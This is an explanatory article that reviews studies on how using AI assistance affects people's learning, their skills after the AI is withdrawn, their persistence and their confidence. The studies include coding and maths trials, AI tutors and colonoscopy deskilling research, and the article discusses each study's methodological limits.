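All 26 people in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. But on the quiz, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

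Shen and Tamkin told all participants to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to copy the AI's code. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so the loss wasn't confined to beginners, although Anthropic calls the group mostly junior.

The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
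|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

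The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, much like the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. Nobody assigned people to these ways of working, so the gap doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The people who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better prepared. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already lost, which would explain both their slow times and their low scores. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise treats the average loss as an effect of AI and the differences between patterns as only descriptive.

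### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor that gives hints

An earlier experiment did assign people to different kinds of help. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only traditional resources such as textbooks.

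KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems, but there was no detectable difference between their test scores and those of pupils who had practised without AI.

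An early version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) suggests that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor's safeguards removed most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns that this doesn't mean pupils could do more on their own.

Ordinary schoolwork shows signs of the same problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses logs from ALEKS, an online maths platform, and concludes that generative AI has cut both the time students spend on problems and the knowledge they gain from them. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. FutureEd notes that the working paper has not been peer reviewed and doesn't establish how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

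### Help that improves unaided work

Other designs have improved what people can do alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared maths help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help among 274 people. Those given ChatGPT's help showed learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given none. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the human tutors' was not significant.

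*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a study by Kestin and colleagues of an AI tutor designed around research on teaching. Students in a university physics course learned more with the tutor than in active-learning classes, which are a tougher comparison than no help at all.

Even ordinary AI tools can help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, and then take tests without it. The paper's July version reports that access to AI raised scores on the first tests by 0.27 standard deviations, and the October version reports that a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. If students chose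 how to use it, though, this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of the six coding groups.

These results may differ from the coding trial's because using AI left students more time for the work that taught them what the test measured. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. A student who lets AI do some of the drafting might spend 40 minutes of an hour reading instead of 20, and should then know more about the topic. In the coding trial, people learned by writing code and fixing errors, which was the work the AI took over.

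This explanation doesn't cover another finding in the July version, that students who had used AI wrote essays with better style and relevance when they worked alone a week later, even though they had practised writing less. They may have learned from the AI's examples. People can learn bad habits in the same way, as did the students who kept making a biased AI's errors when classifying tissue samples.

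Kosmyna and colleagues' widely discussed study of essay writing, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, examines brain activity as well as the essays and gives a gloomier picture. *The Paradox of AI Assistance* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2025) reports that people who wrote with AI remembered their own essays poorly. It also discusses the study's idea of "cognitive debt", the possibility that relying on AI permanently erodes abilities such as memory and critical thinking.

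This study is weak evidence that AI permanently erodes people's abilities, and Liu and colleagues list it among those with small samples. People can be expected to remember less of an essay if an AI wrote much of it. Lower brain activity during assisted writing would show that people were doing less of the work at the time, as they do with a calculator. To show permanent erosion, researchers would have to test many more people writing alone, long after they had stopped using AI.

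### Keeping a skill: doctors who look for polyps

Some of the best evidence on established skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can flag possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before each centre introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

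If AI caused the fall, patients examined without it were worse off, because a missed adenoma may become cancer. But the study wasn't randomised, and the review notes that the season or a change in the mix of patients could have contributed. For example, if doctors started using AI mainly for patients they thought likely to have polyps, those examined without it would have had fewer polyps. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urges caution about blaming AI alone.

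A longer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
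|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their rate was no higher than at the start once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. The group's unadjusted average was higher because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates each performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Experienced doctors' results barely changed.

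The trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall of about 5 percentage points, from 28% to 23%, compared with 6 points in Poland. This trial wasn't randomised either, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect of AI.

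AI might also help doctors while they are still learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better. With only six people, though, one or two unusually good trainees could account for the difference.

### Carrying on after the AI is gone

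Someone who can do a task may still give up on it. Liu and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first two, people solved fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, that got progressively harder. A randomly chosen group had an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

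| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying. The rule therefore removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, leaving more weak solvers in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

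People did worse alone after using AI in all three experiments, but the evidence that they gave up more easily is less consistent. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of persistence. People who had copied answers to the practice problems had more reason to think they couldn't solve the next one, though Liu and colleagues treat skipping as independent of ability because wrong answers carried no penalty. People who had copied answers had also made fewer mistakes, so they had seen fewer of the corrections that appeared after a wrong answer. Earlier comparisons of human-AI teams linked this kind of feedback to better results.

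Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After getting a few answers from AI in seconds, people may feel that spending two minutes on a fraction problem is a waste of time. Some participants may also have resented losing the tool partway through, especially as their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The control group in the later experiments lost a sidebar too, but it held only old solutions or general test tips, which people would hardly miss.

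In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group (77%), which never had AI. This resembles the pattern in the coding trial, but it is hard to interpret because people chose how to use the AI. People who had access to AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups had practised without AI, so the difference presumably reflects who chose not to use it. The same kind of selection could explain much of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

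Researchers also can't easily be sure that people in online experiments work alone when told to. In the first pilot of the coding trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and Shen and Tamkin later used screen recordings to check. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help, but anyone who ignored the request would have made the comparison less clear.

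### Confidence in one's own reasoning

In a study published in April 2026, Sarah Baldeo asked 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada to complete ten simulated work tasks with AI, such as making plans from incomplete information. According to Business News This Week, 58% agreed that the AI "did most of the thinking". Those participants also reported less confidence in their own reasoning and less ownership of their ideas. People who changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions reported more confidence.

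These are correlations between people's own reports. People who are already sure of their judgement are more likely to overrule an AI, so confidence could cause the overruling. Everyone used AI, so the study can't show whether they would have felt more confident without it. AfroTech's *Study Finds More Reliance on GenAI Is Linked to Lower Confidence* reports that Baldeo recruited people through channels including LinkedIn, professional networks and direct invitations. They may not be typical workers.

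Baldeo also heads an advisory firm in the field. In the firm's press release (ID Quotient, 2026), she says that people who overrode the AI were more confident "because of tool usage". The study can't support that claim or the opposite one, that AI undermined anyone's confidence.

A randomised experiment found a different result. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people wrote plans for events. In the first, 200 people could ask an AI for advice, and those who did tended to be less confident in themselves beforehand. That could produce a pattern like Baldeo's even if AI had no effect on confidence. In the second, the researchers randomly gave AI advice to some of 300 people, and it made them more confident in both the AI and themselves.

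People who use AI can be too confident. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people with AI scored higher on reasoning tests than people working alone, but overestimated how well they had done. Someone who mistakes an AI's success for her own may agree to do the next job without it and find that she can't. But people sometimes notice when they have learned less. In the coding trial, the group with AI learned less than the group without it and also rated their own learning lower.

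### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, though Contractor and Reyes followed up after a week. An immediate test can show that people learned less in an assisted session, but a programmer who scores 50% on it might catch up the first time her code fails at work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an exploratory randomised trial in UK classrooms, calls for longer studies of whether the immediate benefits of supervised AI tutoring last.

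The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found that the effects of AI didn't differ significantly with the length of the teaching programme. But programme length measures how long students used AI, not how much they could still do months after they stopped.

Pedersen and colleagues have the longest follow-up of these studies. On average, the final phase came 23.8 months after the first colonoscopy in the trial for inexperienced doctors and 11.8 months after it for experienced doctors. The doctors had used AI much more recently than that. The average procedure in the final phase took place about six months after the average AI-assisted one for inexperienced doctors and about four months after it for experienced doctors. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that long-term studies are especially needed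 among adults and professionals, who may use AI at work for years before they have to manage without it.
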